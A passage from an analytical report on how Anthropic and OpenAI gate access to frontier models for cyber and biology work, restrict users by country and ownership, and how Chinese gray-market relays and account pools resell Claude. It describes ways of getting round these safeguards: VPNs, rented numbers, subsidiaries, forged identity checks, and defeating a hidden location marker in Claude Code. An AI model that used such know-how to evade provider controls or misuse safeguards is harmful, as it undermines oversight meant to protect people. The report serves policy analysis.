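| Data retention | Separate from Daybreak approval | Required, unless the customer has an exemption |
| Work for clients | Separate partner programme | Separate approval for each service or product |

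### One flaw at every level

Suppose the homework company from the earlier sections publishes its blog with Ghost, a program for running websites. In 2026 attackers exploited an SQL injection flaw in Ghost. This type of flaw lets a visitor send commands to the site's database by putting them in text that the site should treat as ordinary input. An engineer at the company wants to know whether its server is at risk.

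The engineer needs no approval to ask a Claude or GPT model to explain the published flaw, review the company's own code and help install the update. Anthropic and OpenAI leave this work open to everyone, although a classifier may still block it by mistake.

With Blue or Defense Access, the engineer can then ask whether an outsider could reach the flaw on this server, search the logs for signs of a break-in, and confirm that the update worked. At OpenAI they would have to pick a model such as GPT-6 Sol, because Blue makes no difference on GPT-6.2 Astra. The most convincing way to confirm a flaw is to exploit it, but it is unclear whether the defensive tiers allow this. Anthropic lists "validation" of vulnerabilities under Defense Access but exploit development under Red Team Access. Its safeguards blocked 46 of 50 benchmark tasks at the defensive level, though those tasks may have been more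 ambitious than a single test on a blog.

With Red or Red Team Access, a tester can have the model write a working exploit, run it against the server and see how much of the company's network an intruder could reach. The homework company would probably not qualify at Anthropic, which reserves this tier for testing firms and in-house teams that mainly do offensive security work. It would have to hire a testing firm, which would need access to the tier and separate approval to work for clients. Specialized Access would be relevant only if the flaw were in something like power grid control software.

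No tier allows the engineer to run the exploit against a competitor's blog, yet that request could differ from the permitted one only in the server's address. OpenAI requires users to have permission to test, and Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Both companies verify the tester, but neither's programme page describes a technical check that the server belongs to the customer, so they largely rely on the tester's word about the target.

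### A short list or an open application

In April the two companies appeared to disagree about whom to trust. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* contrasted OpenAI's plan to give thousands of verified people access with the roughly 40 organizations that, by its count, had Mythos Preview. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Small hospitals and volunteer programmers face the same attackers as large banks, usually with far less help.

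Anthropic's argument for starting with a short access list depended on timing. In June it said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. It also expected many other AI companies to have similar models within six to twelve months, possibly without protections against misuse. If that was right, a short list gave the owners of the most important software a head start. The argument weakens as comparable models spread, because attackers can use those models instead and the restriction then mainly affects the defenders left off the list.

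A head start is also worth less if nobody can use it to fix flaws. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 of these have so far received a high or critical severity rating. But by June, Anthropic considered checking, reporting and patching the flaws to be the bottleneck. When it launched a new defence programme on 8 October, it acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough (Anthropic, 2026). This evidence supports giving more people help with patching more strongly than it supports giving more people a model that finds new flaws.

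The choice of partners also has commercial consequences. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. A security company with the model could find flaws and build products that a rival without it could not match. The article also noted that selective access lets the labs make money from models they consider too dangerous to sell openly. The labs therefore have a financial incentive to admit the customers they have reason to vet.

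Anthropic's and OpenAI's approaches have become more similar since April. Anthropic now accepts applications from individuals and gives them a version of Mythos, while OpenAI reserves GPT-6 Cyber for organizations it has approved twice. Both companies now make access fairly easy to get for defensive work and much harder to get for offensive work. This division seems sensible because a mistaken approval at the lower tier does less harm, but it depends on the classifiers being able to distinguish defensive from offensive work.

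Researchers' experiences of applying vary. AppSec Santa (2026) describes being blocked in the morning and approved that afternoon. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* reports approval within a few days, but its author doubted that the remaining ban on writing ransomware was a firm technical barrier. Van de Meer had to show an ID and point to public evidence such as a blog, and still thought the access restriction was right. People who are approved quickly may be more willing to write about it, so these accounts cannot show how often either programme turns away good researchers.

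The companies report some of the delays and mistakes in their help pages. Anthropic aims to review Red Team applications in two weeks but is taking longer because of high demand. Applicants get any lower tier they qualify for while they wait, and those refused can reapply after seven days. OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue after an error in its verification process. It apologised, but the affected users had to reapply with no guarantee of regaining access. OpenAI's support staff cannot give details of the checks behind an ordinary refusal, so a researcher who fails may never learn what to correct.

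Other critics object to gated access itself. *Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026) compares the CVP's identity check, monitoring and government role with the demands that spread through online poker and cryptocurrency exchanges. It also discusses a hacker who attacked South Korean banks with an open-source tool and commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude Code. The security firm CrowdStrike traced him without an identity register, through files he had left open on the internet. The case shows that investigators can catch an attacker without gated access, and that gating does not stop one who uses open tools. It leaves open what he could have done with a model that had no cyber safeguards.

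According to Avis, the hacker in the same case had used an AI assistant to draft a CV that presented him as a security researcher and listed the attacks among his achievements. There is no sign that he used it to apply to either programme. But red-team applicants have to prove, among other things, that they are skilled at breaking into systems, and criminals can have that skill too. Anthropic asks for evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough.

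It is hard to judge how well the vetting works, because neither company has published how many people or organizations have applied, how many it approved or refused, or how many approved users it caught misusing their access. OpenAI's "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams were planned numbers, and the Glasswing total counts partners that Anthropic mostly chose itself. Outsiders would need refusal figures to tell whether the programmes exclude too many defenders, and misuse figures to tell whether they admit too many attackers.

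These decisions matter more as providers hold back their strongest models from the public. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organizations and individuals it has vetted through its verification programmes. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. Until now, a defender whom Anthropic refused could still use the newest public model with its safeguards on, but during the pause that defender will have to use an older one.

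## Tiered access for biology and chemistry

Biology has the same dual-use problem as cybersecurity, but mistakes are much harder to repair. When attackers exploited the flaw in Ghost, website owners could protect themselves from that attack by installing an update. A vaccine against a new virus takes months at best, and a single successful attack could kill a great many people before one is ready.

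The main worry here is therefore the lone misuser, and a limit on accounts per person does little to stop someone who needs only one. The provider has to correctly judge each customer it approves, which requires more than an ID and a selfie.

### What a better filter cannot fix

Anthropic's tests indicated that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help not available elsewhere. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples of how hard it is to separate that help from ordinary medicine. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash.

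Anthropic at first blocked almost all biology questions on Fable 5 and sent them to a weaker model, Opus 5. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules for what its classifier should catch, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, the number of biology questions sent to Opus 5 fell by about 85%. Most of the reduction came from shrinking the *safety margin*, Anthropic's term for questions that are very probably harmless but that the classifier blocks because they resemble risky ones.

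This helped students, doctors and patients trying to understand their lab results, but it did little for virologists. Anthropic still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design on Fable because it considers the work itself dual-use, so a more precise classifier would keep blocking those questions. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes checking who is asking only when a request falls into this "grey zone".

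### Evidence from an institution

A passport shows who a virologist is, but not whether they have a laboratory or a reason to study a dangerous virus. Their university can supply better evidence. Laboratories work at one of four *biosafety levels*, which Stanford University's *APB Charge 2024* (2024) describes as sets of working practices, safety equipment and building safeguards matched to the risk of the organism. Universities also have committees that review hazardous projects, including *dual-use research of concern*, the small subset of research that someone could foreseeably use to cause serious harm.

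A provider can ask whether an applicant's institution exists, whether it does this kind of work, who supervises the project and why the project needs the model. Faking these details is far harder than registering a company, because a real institute has staff and years of publications and grants.

Some honest applicants will have few official approvals to show, though, because biosafety committees were developed for physical experiments and may never review a project done entirely on a computer. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* mainly covers certain federally funded research, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. A privately funded start-up that designs proteins on rented computers could be legitimate and still have no official approval to send to OpenAI.

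### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI takes separate applications for its general models and its specialised biology model. The application for the general models, described in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, is for organizations. Independent biologists have no equivalent here to Daybreak Blue, the cybersecurity tier that individuals can join.

Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply. They also need a research purpose that fits their institution's mission, so a marketing firm applying to do vaccine research would stand out. Approved customers may use the programme only for the activities in their application, such as drug development, genomics, public health work or supervised teaching. They must tell OpenAI if the information they gave changes materially.

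Much of the contract concerns the customer's staff, including channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person who monitors how colleagues use the programme. The customer must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. If someone uses the customer's credentials in breach of the terms and a third party makes a claim, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, unless it is a government body that cannot legally agree to this. OpenAI can suspend access at any time without a refund.

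The second route leads to GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable model for the life sciences. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched it in April 2026 for selected enterprise customers. OpenAI's *Request access* asks for research with a clear public benefit and a designated person who is accountable for safety. The institution must give access only to staff with an approved need and withdraw it promptly when the need ends. Finally, the person who submits the form shows a government ID and supplies basic business information. OpenAI calls this "a brief verification step", although it is the main check for ordinary API customers. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme that also offers the model to vetted developers and government partners who build defences against biological threats.

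OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, a help page for institutions that already have a service agreement, describes most directly what approval changes. Approved customers get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but the models still block anything associated with weaponization "or other acute risks", and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse. The page does not define where dual-use work ends and weaponization begins. This must frustrate researchers working near the boundary, but a precise public definition would also help anyone trying to stay just inside it.

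### Anthropic's programme

Anthropic has exempted some customers from its biology safeguards since at least May 2025. At that time, Anthropic manually checked whether each organization was legitimate and complied with its policies, and how well the organization protected its information. Those customers could use models whose output the classifiers did not restrict.

The current route is the Life Sciences Verification Program (LSVP), which adjusts the safeguards instead of removing them. It covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic developed it with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by late August 2026. According to R&D World, it was still open only by invitation to selected American organizations in early September. Life sciences researchers can now apply.

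Being a verified scientist is not enough to get the looser rules. In August Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to research groups. The head of a laboratory had to prove their position at an academic or nonprofit institution and could then add the rest of the group. But Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said biologists and chemists would still be limited to Opus-class models, so passing this check did not give them access to the company's strongest biology model.

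The programme's value to a researcher depends on the task. Fable 5.2, which anyone can use, and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. On a general test of scientific computing, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, so the safeguards barely lower the score. They matter more in protein design. Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a test of designing new proteins that attach to a chosen target, a common early step in developing a drug. The cheaper Opus 5.5 scored 82.6%, but only with its safeguards off. For this kind of work, permission seems to matter more than having the best model.

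As in the cybersecurity programme, Anthropic retains Mythos users' data, by default for 30 days. Some cybersecurity customers have an exemption, but Anthropic mentions none for biologists. Drug companies may find this hard to accept until Anthropic offers its planned customer-controlled storage, because an unpatented molecule is among their most valuable secrets.

Chemists fit awkwardly into both companies' arrangements. Anthropic's limits on Fable apply to them, but the programme that offers a way around those limits is for the life sciences. OpenAI's list of approved uses includes drug development but does not mention chemistry. A medicinal chemist can probably qualify at either company. Someone who studies pesticides or industrial solvents has a weaker claim, although their questions may raise the same concerns about toxicity.

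### Specialised models and managed access

Along with general models, AI tools that predict a protein's shape or design new genetic sequences are part of the problem. University groups and small companies build such tools and often publish the weights for anyone to download, after which the developer can no longer check who uses them. *Managed access* is a compromise between publishing a tool and keeping it private, in which the developer gives particular users access under particular conditions. Carter and Butchello (2026) develop this idea in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological risks.

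Google DeepMind has used a simple form of tiered access for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Since November 2024, academics have been able to request the model's weights for non-commercial use, and Google decides on each request. The restriction probably protects Google's commercial interests at least as much as it protects the public.

A 2025 study in *Science* by Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues, many of them at Microsoft, led to an arrangement that ties access more closely to risk. Some of the data could have helped people evade safety checks, so the researchers gave it to an independent body, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which divides the material into tiers by how hazardous it is. Applicants state their identity, affiliation and intended use, and experts review the request. The evidence required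 of an applicant depends on the tier.

In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose shifting effort from inspecting content to verifying and monitoring users. They argue that filters are badly suited to biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do from its sequence, so a filter that looks for known threats will miss new ones. In the first of their three tiers, research institutions act as "trust anchors" that vouch for users.

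Their objection is strongest for design tools, where the output is a string of letters. It applies less to Claude or GPT, whose users usually explain in words what they want. A university that vouches for its employees knows who they are but would not normally see what they ask a model. Vouching also leaves out people without an institution.

Axios reported that more than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data that developers use for training. Such controls could limit even models that anyone can download. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data for their openly published model of genetic sequences, although someone else could train the model further on the missing data.

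### What DNA suppliers have learned

Companies that make DNA to order have faced a similar decision for much longer. Many of them use software to compare each ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and also check who the buyer is and whether they belong to a real institution. If the sequence looks dangerous, staff ask about its purpose and the laboratory's biosafety approval before deciding whether to fill the order. Most orders therefore need only a light check, as do most questions to Claude.

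The leading gene synthesis suppliers agreed on common screening rules in 2009 through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which estimates that its members account for roughly 80% of the world's capacity. Suppliers outside the consortium can screen less or not at all.

Tests have found serious gaps in supplier screening. In 2023 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, ordered lightly disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The researchers did not build the virus, which would have taken considerable skill, so they tested only the screening, not the other steps needed to make a weapon.

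Wittmann and colleagues tested only the screening software. They used AI to redesign 72 proteins of concern, producing more than 70,000 variants, and ran them through screening tools that suppliers use. The tools missed many of the variants. After their developers patched them, the tools caught about 97% of the variants that seemed most likely to work like the originals. The study involved no laboratory work, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have been harmful.

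If a customer splits an order among several suppliers, each may see only a short, unremarkable sequence and a customer with a plausible address. Better software would not solve this problem, because linking the pieces requires seeing all the orders and recognising that they came from the same buyer. Suppliers have little wish to pool their records, because they compete with each other and their customers treat sequences as trade secrets. SecureDNA, a nonprofit screening service, uses encryption to check an order without learning what it is. That removes one objection to sharing, but suppliers would still need a common way to recognise a customer.

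If a customer divides a project between OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies are in much the same position as DNA suppliers. They do have one advantage, because they can see how a customer's questions develop over weeks, while a DNA supplier sees only an order and perhaps a sentence about its purpose.

### When the institution is the risk

Checks on institutions work best against outsiders who pretend to be scientists, and do much less to stop real scientists who intend harm. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher at an Army laboratory. He died before a trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not settle the matter. If the FBI was right, the attacker worked at an excellent institution with a biosafety programme and had a stated project of obvious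 public benefit.

A state weapons programme could have all of these as well. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (quoted in CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). Requests had come through a platform for life-science researchers, and some of the users had ties to military institutions (Tom's Guide, *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*). The users had obscured their purposes, and a single request could look legitimate. Anthropic's wording is cautious, and the cases do not prove that anyone was building a weapon. They do suggest that a professional affiliation is weak evidence of a legitimate purpose when the user's own government may have the harmful one. *Anthropic report*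 (Gounder, 2026), a physician's commentary on the cases, points out that Anthropic acted voluntarily and that the cases also expose gaps in DNA screening and federal research rules.

The companies' own exemptions can go wrong too. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic then downgraded a verdict from its February risk report. Contractors are a different group from approved scientists, but the episode shows how large an exemption can become before anyone corrects it.

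The programmes' main defence against misuse of approved accounts is to keep some safeguards in place after approval. Someone who steals a GPT-Rosalind account, or an employee who decides to misuse one, still faces the block on weaponization and the monitoring. The institution also has reason to keep watch, since it could lose access and face a large bill. These precautions are sensible, but the 24-hour reporting rule applies only once the institution suspects something, and suspending the account cannot undo what the user has already learned. The strongest argument for the programmes may be that an attacker needs more than knowledge. They would still have to obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work, which gives DNA suppliers and colleagues further chances to notice.

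## Restrictions by country and by ownership

Unlike the vetting described so far, country rules don't depend on what a customer is likely to do with a model. Anthropic refuses to serve a children's hospital in Chengdu for the same reason it refuses a weapons laboratory there. To apply these rules, it only has to establish where customers are and who owns them, though both are hard to check remotely.

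Anthropic offers its services only in the countries on its supported list. Sputnik's *美国公司禁止俄中等国公司使用Claude* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency, names China, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba, Venezuela, Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen among the unsupported countries. In 2025 Anthropic's help pages limited Claude.ai, its chat service, to customers "physically located" in a supported region. Under that wording, access depended on where customers were rather than their nationality or residence, so a Shanghai resident could use Claude.ai while visiting Lisbon.

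### Guessing where a user is

Every request arrives from a network address, and commercial databases match blocks of addresses to countries. The address shows the location of the last machine to handle the traffic, which may not be where the user is. A *VPN* (virtual private network) passes a user's traffic through a server somewhere else, so the AI provider sees only that server's address. Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, reports reaching Claude from mainland China through a VPN server in Singapore without triggering an identity check (*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, 2026). A provider can block addresses that belong to known VPN companies, but many honest firms also send their employees' traffic through VPNs for security.

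Checking a phone number by text message at sign-up shows which country's operator issued the number and that someone could read the message. People can rent a foreign number for a single message, and emigrants often keep their old number.

The first digits of a payment card identify the bank that issued it, and therefore usually the country. Anthropic tells customers that their billing address must match the card's country of origin. This check shows where a customer banks, which may not be where they live. A Chinese student in Melbourne may pay with a card from home, and her parents in Chengdu could pay with her Australian one. Banks in some countries can compare the billing address with their own records, but elsewhere a customer can often enter any plausible address.

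The card rules also seem to have changed. iFeng's *Anthropic拟全面封禁地下通道* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic was rejecting cards issued by Chinese banks. *Claude封号简史* (袁, 2026) reported that by October, Claude's payment page offered UnionPay, the main Chinese card network, and let customers choose China as their billing region. The change makes sense for customers such as a student in Melbourne who has a Chinese card but lives in a supported country.

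An identity document shows citizenship or, for a residence permit, the right to live somewhere. Like the Russian passport holders mentioned earlier, some Chinese passport holders have reported losing their accounts after an identity check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*. One passed a check on 31 October but lost the account after a second check on 12 November, while others kept their accounts. If these reports are accurate, a Chinese passport does not by itself lead to a ban.

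Since each signal is weak, a provider can look for combinations that don't fit, such as a Singapore network address with a Ukrainian phone number and a Chinese card. But expatriates produce the same combinations, and a careful user can make all the signals match. Chinese users cannot work out which signals matter. 袁 describes one who took no precautions. His computer was set to Shanghai time and Chinese, Claude's stored notes listed his location as mainland China, and his three accounts still worked. Another was at first afraid to write to Claude in anything but English. Anthropic closed his account after more than a year because its system had classified him as under 18.

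### The hidden marker in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, runs on the customer's own computer, so it can read settings that would not otherwise reach Anthropic's servers. From version 2.1.91, released on 2 April 2026, it used one of these settings to look for users in China (The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*).

Schmalbach (2026) reverse-engineered Claude Code and described the mechanism in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*. The check ran only if the user had pointed Claude Code at an address other than Anthropic's. Customers of unauthorised resellers have to do this, as do employees whose company runs its own gateway. Claude Code compared the address with a concealed list of 147 domains, which included large Chinese technology companies and apparent resellers, and with 11 keywords such as "deepseek".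 It also checked whether the computer's time zone was Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi.

Claude Code then hid the result in the line that gives the model today's date. It chose one of four nearly identical apostrophes for the word "Today's", depending on the address, and wrote the date with slashes instead of hyphens if the time zone was Chinese. Most readers would not notice the differences between the eight possible combinations, but a computer can detect them. If the reseller passed the text along unchanged, Anthropic could read the marker when it received the request.

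The time-zone test checked the name of the computer's time zone, so it ignored Singapore, Hong Kong and Taipei, which keep the same time as Shanghai but have different time-zone names. Anyone could evade the test by changing the setting, which takes a few seconds. It would also have flagged an American visiting Shanghai if her employer used its own gateway. Schmalbach found no attempt to look up the user's network address or detect a VPN, and did not test whether the marker reached Anthropic in practice.

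After users exposed the code at the end of June, an Anthropic engineer called it "an experiment we launched in March" to combat unauthorised resellers and distillation, according to the security firm Malwarebytes. Anthropic removed the code. It had shipped ten weeks before the US government's order of 12 June, which cut foreign nationals off from two Claude models, although Malwarebytes suggested that the order may have prompted the check.

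A web developer who had studied the code called it a "serious breach of user trust" (Belanger, 2026, *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance*). Schmalbach thought Anthropic had good reasons to look for resellers, but that it should have told customers that prompts might carry information about their route. Anthropic could have done that without revealing which punctuation to look for. A reseller who knew the exact marker could rewrite the line, so the method would work only until someone inspected the program closely, which happened after about three months.

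### The majority-ownership rule

Location signals don't reveal that an office in Singapore belongs to a Chinese company, because its network address, phone number and card can all be genuinely Singaporean. In early September 2025 Anthropic therefore extended its ban to organizations controlled by companies from unsupported regions, wherever they operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) specifies that this includes any entity "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly," by companies headquartered in those regions.

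Suppose a Singapore software firm wants to buy access to Claude. Its founders own 30% of the shares, and a Cayman Islands holding company owns the other 70%. A Shanghai company owns 60% of the holding company, and an American fund owns the remaining 40%.

There are two ways to calculate the Shanghai company's indirect stake in the Singapore firm. The first is to multiply the two holdings, which gives 0.60 × 0.70 = 42%, below the threshold. The second is to check who holds the majority at each layer. Under this method, the Shanghai company controls the Cayman company, which controls the Singapore firm, so the whole 70% counts and Anthropic should refuse the firm. The US Treasury uses the second method when it applies sanctions to subsidiaries. Anthropic's announcement does not specify a method, but it describes the rule as meant to exclude companies subject to control from places like China,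 which fits the second method better.

If the Shanghai company sells part of its stake and keeps 45% of the Cayman company, the 50% test no longer covers the Singapore firm by either method. But the Shanghai company may have as much control as before if its shares carry extra votes or it can appoint most of the directors. Anthropic's broader wording about control would then still apply. Control is much harder to check than ownership, though, because the relevant terms may be in a private agreement between shareholders.

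Even the simple version of the example requires information that Anthropic may not have. Anthropic does not list owners among the details its business check asks for. The Singapore register would show the Cayman company as a shareholder, but the Cayman register doesn't show the public who owns that company. A *nominee*, who holds shares on another person's behalf, can hide the owner at either layer. Many countries require companies to report only beneficial owners with more than 25%, so three Chinese companies with 20% each could hold a majority without any of them appearing. If an individual in Shanghai owned the firm directly, the 50% clause would not literally apply, because it refers to companies.

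The owners of the largest companies' foreign offices, such as ByteDance's, are well known. The Financial Times nevertheless reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Ant Group had got around the restrictions with overseas entities, cloud services and VPNs, as Chang (2026) recounts in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*. According to iFeng, the methods included having employees open personal accounts abroad, which the employer paid for, and having a Singapore subsidiary buy access that engineers in China used over the company's internal network. Anthropic sees only an individual customer in the first case, and has to recognise the subsidiary's name in the second.

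The rule can also exclude people who look eligible. In November 2026 Russian media reported that Anthropic would soon cut off employees of Russian companies working abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a 'new' Claude AI ban* (2026) pointed out that the restriction dated from the previous year. For example, a German programmer in Berlin could have a German passport, payment card and network address, but if her employer has a parent company in Moscow, Anthropic still bars the employer.

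### OpenAI, Google and the clouds

OpenAI does not offer its products in China either, but its restriction has been easier to get around. According to WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* (2026), people in China can generally use ChatGPT with a VPN, a foreign phone number and an international payment method. Anthropic often bans people who have taken the same precautions. iFeng quotes Anthropic as saying it is the only frontier AI company that explicitly refuses to sell to companies controlled from restricted regions. If that is right, the Singapore firm in the example could still buy access from OpenAI, provided it passed OpenAI's other checks.

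Google also publishes a list of places where developers can use its Gemini API, and China and Russia are not on it. In 2025 the same page suggested that developers in unlisted places try Gemini through Google's cloud platform, which has separate terms. Microsoft's Azure cloud likewise sold OpenAI's models under Microsoft's own contracts. When OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024, Microsoft said that nothing had changed for eligible Chinese customers of Azure.

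Cloud companies let customers choose which data centre handles their requests, so a request processed in Singapore may come from another country. Anthropic applies its ownership rule to cloud platforms as well as its own services (Kommersant, 2026, *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России*). But if a Singapore firm with a Shanghai shareholder buys Claude on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon holds the customer records, so Anthropic depends on Amazon to notice the shareholder.

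### How much gets through

Some third parties clearly get around Anthropic's restrictions. The company acknowledges this in the documents for its planned stock market listing, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), but the extent of the circumvention is much harder to estimate.

Qian writes that Singapore "surprisingly" led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026, and seems to imply by putting the word in quotation marks that many of those users were really in China. The ranking probably comes from Anthropic's usage index, which divides a country's share of Claude.ai use by its share of the world's working-age population. Singapore came first in the February 2026 sample. If Anthropic locates users by network address, the index counts anyone in China who uses a Singapore VPN as being in Singapore.

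But rich countries use Claude more anyway. In 2025 Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher income per person had, on average, a 0.7% higher usage index. That September, the index was 4.6 for Singapore and 2.9 for Canada. Singapore's income per person is roughly 1.7 times Canada's, which would raise the index by a factor of about 1.7^0.7 ≈ 1.45, from 2.9 to 4.2. By this rough estimate, income explains most of the gap, and VPNs and all other factors account for less than a tenth of Singapore's use. The estimate would change with a different comparison country. By July 2026 Australia had taken first place, with more than six times the use its population would predict (Tarre, 2026, *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says*).

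The index also covers only the chat service and not the API, which resellers and corporate subsidiaries mostly use. Singapore's ranking therefore could not show the largest routes around the restrictions, even if VPN users accounted for all of it.

Anthropic's enforcement figures don't settle the question either. The company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). Using Claude from an unsupported region is one of several grounds for a ban, and Anthropic does not publish a breakdown by reason. Customers it found to be breaking its policies or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue*). 袁 assumes that Chinese users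 account for a large part of this and may well be right, but the figure covers every kind of violation.

### Security against access

Anthropic gives two main reasons for the ownership rule. Chinese law can force a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of what its employees want or where its offices are. Such companies could also use Claude to build tools for the military, or distill it to improve competing models. Both reasons hold even if some users evade the rule. The companies Anthropic worries about most have valuable code and business plans, which iFeng notes they rarely send through unauthorised resellers. If Anthropic can close the subsidiary and cloud routes, the rule may hinder a company like ByteDance more than it hinders a student using a VPN.

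The rules currently have a heavy effect on people who pose no obvious threat. WIRED spoke to Chinese academics and engineers who prefer Claude to domestic models for writing code. They can't buy it legitimately, so many use resellers. Qian argues that this makes everyone less safe, because the provider sees the reseller's address instead of the user's and can't tell which user sent which request. This is a real drawback, although users with a VPN and a rented phone number were already hard to trace.

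Critics also argue that exclusion helps Chinese AI companies by handing them customers. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), an AFP report, says the absence of OpenAI's products spurred the growth of models from Alibaba and Baidu. It probably helped, but China also requires AI services to register with the government, so American chatbots might never have competed there freely. The demand for smuggled Claude suggests that many programmers don't yet consider the domestic models a full substitute. Qian told WIRED that Chinese models were six to nine months behind. If that gap narrows, a ban will deprive Chinese companies of less, and its effect will increasingly be just to reduce Anthropic's sales.

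In a February 2025 interview that 袁 recounts, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a less sweeping policy, under which American companies could offer China AI through an API for work such as drug development and energy while restricting military uses. Anthropic would then have to distinguish drug researchers from weapons researchers. Its biology programme tries to do this by relying partly on the researcher's institution, but Anthropic has little reason to trust a Chinese university's assurance if, as it argues, Chinese organizations cannot refuse their own government.

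## How resellers bring barred users to closed models

A programmer in Chengdu who wants Claude but has no foreign bank card can buy access from a *gray-market reseller*, a seller without the provider's permission. Chinese customers call such a service a *transfer station* (中转站), and security researchers often call it a relay. The programmer pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and gets a key issued by the station. Her software sends requests to the station's server outside China. The station attaches a credential from one of its Anthropic accounts, forwards the request, returns the answer and subtracts the cost from her balance. She needs neither a VPN nor a foreign card, as Qian explains, and she has no Anthropic account that the company could ask her to verify.

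These sellers operate fairly openly. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes them advertising on the programming site GitHub, the shopping site Taobao and the messaging app Telegram. The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* quotes an occupant of a Beijing office building who counted six such businesses among roughly 30 tenants. The ten busiest relay stations tracked in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) draw a combined 3.6 million visits a month.

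The security firm Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning data and later raised the count to more than 80,000, according to *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026). There are probably far fewer resellers than servers. One seller can run many servers, and some developers have built private relays because they don't trust a stranger with their code.

### A chain of specialists

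Few people in this market handle every step themselves. Account merchants register accounts in bulk or buy them from others. Phone-verification services rent out foreign numbers, and card merchants sell virtual payment cards that pass American and European billing checks. Other specialists reverse-engineer Anthropic's software to learn how its detection works and when it changes. Some suppliers can also get an account through an identity check, using forged documents or real people who agree to show their faces.

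The accounts then go into an *account pool*, which puts dozens or hundreds of them behind a single address. The pool's software tracks how much each account can still send and moves traffic elsewhere when the provider closes an account. Besides accounts from the companies that make the models, operators also extract access from programming tools with built-in models, such as Kiro and Antigravity, according to Lenhard. It makes no difference to the operator whether a request reaches Claude through Anthropic or through an app that pays Anthropic.

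A transfer station sells access to customers through a website in Chinese, with a billing system and often a WeChat group for support. Many operators run both the pool and the station. Their customers include students, professors, programmers and small software companies, some of which build the access into their own products. Other customers buy wholesale and resell to individuals on Taobao, so a request may pass through several resellers before it reaches the provider.

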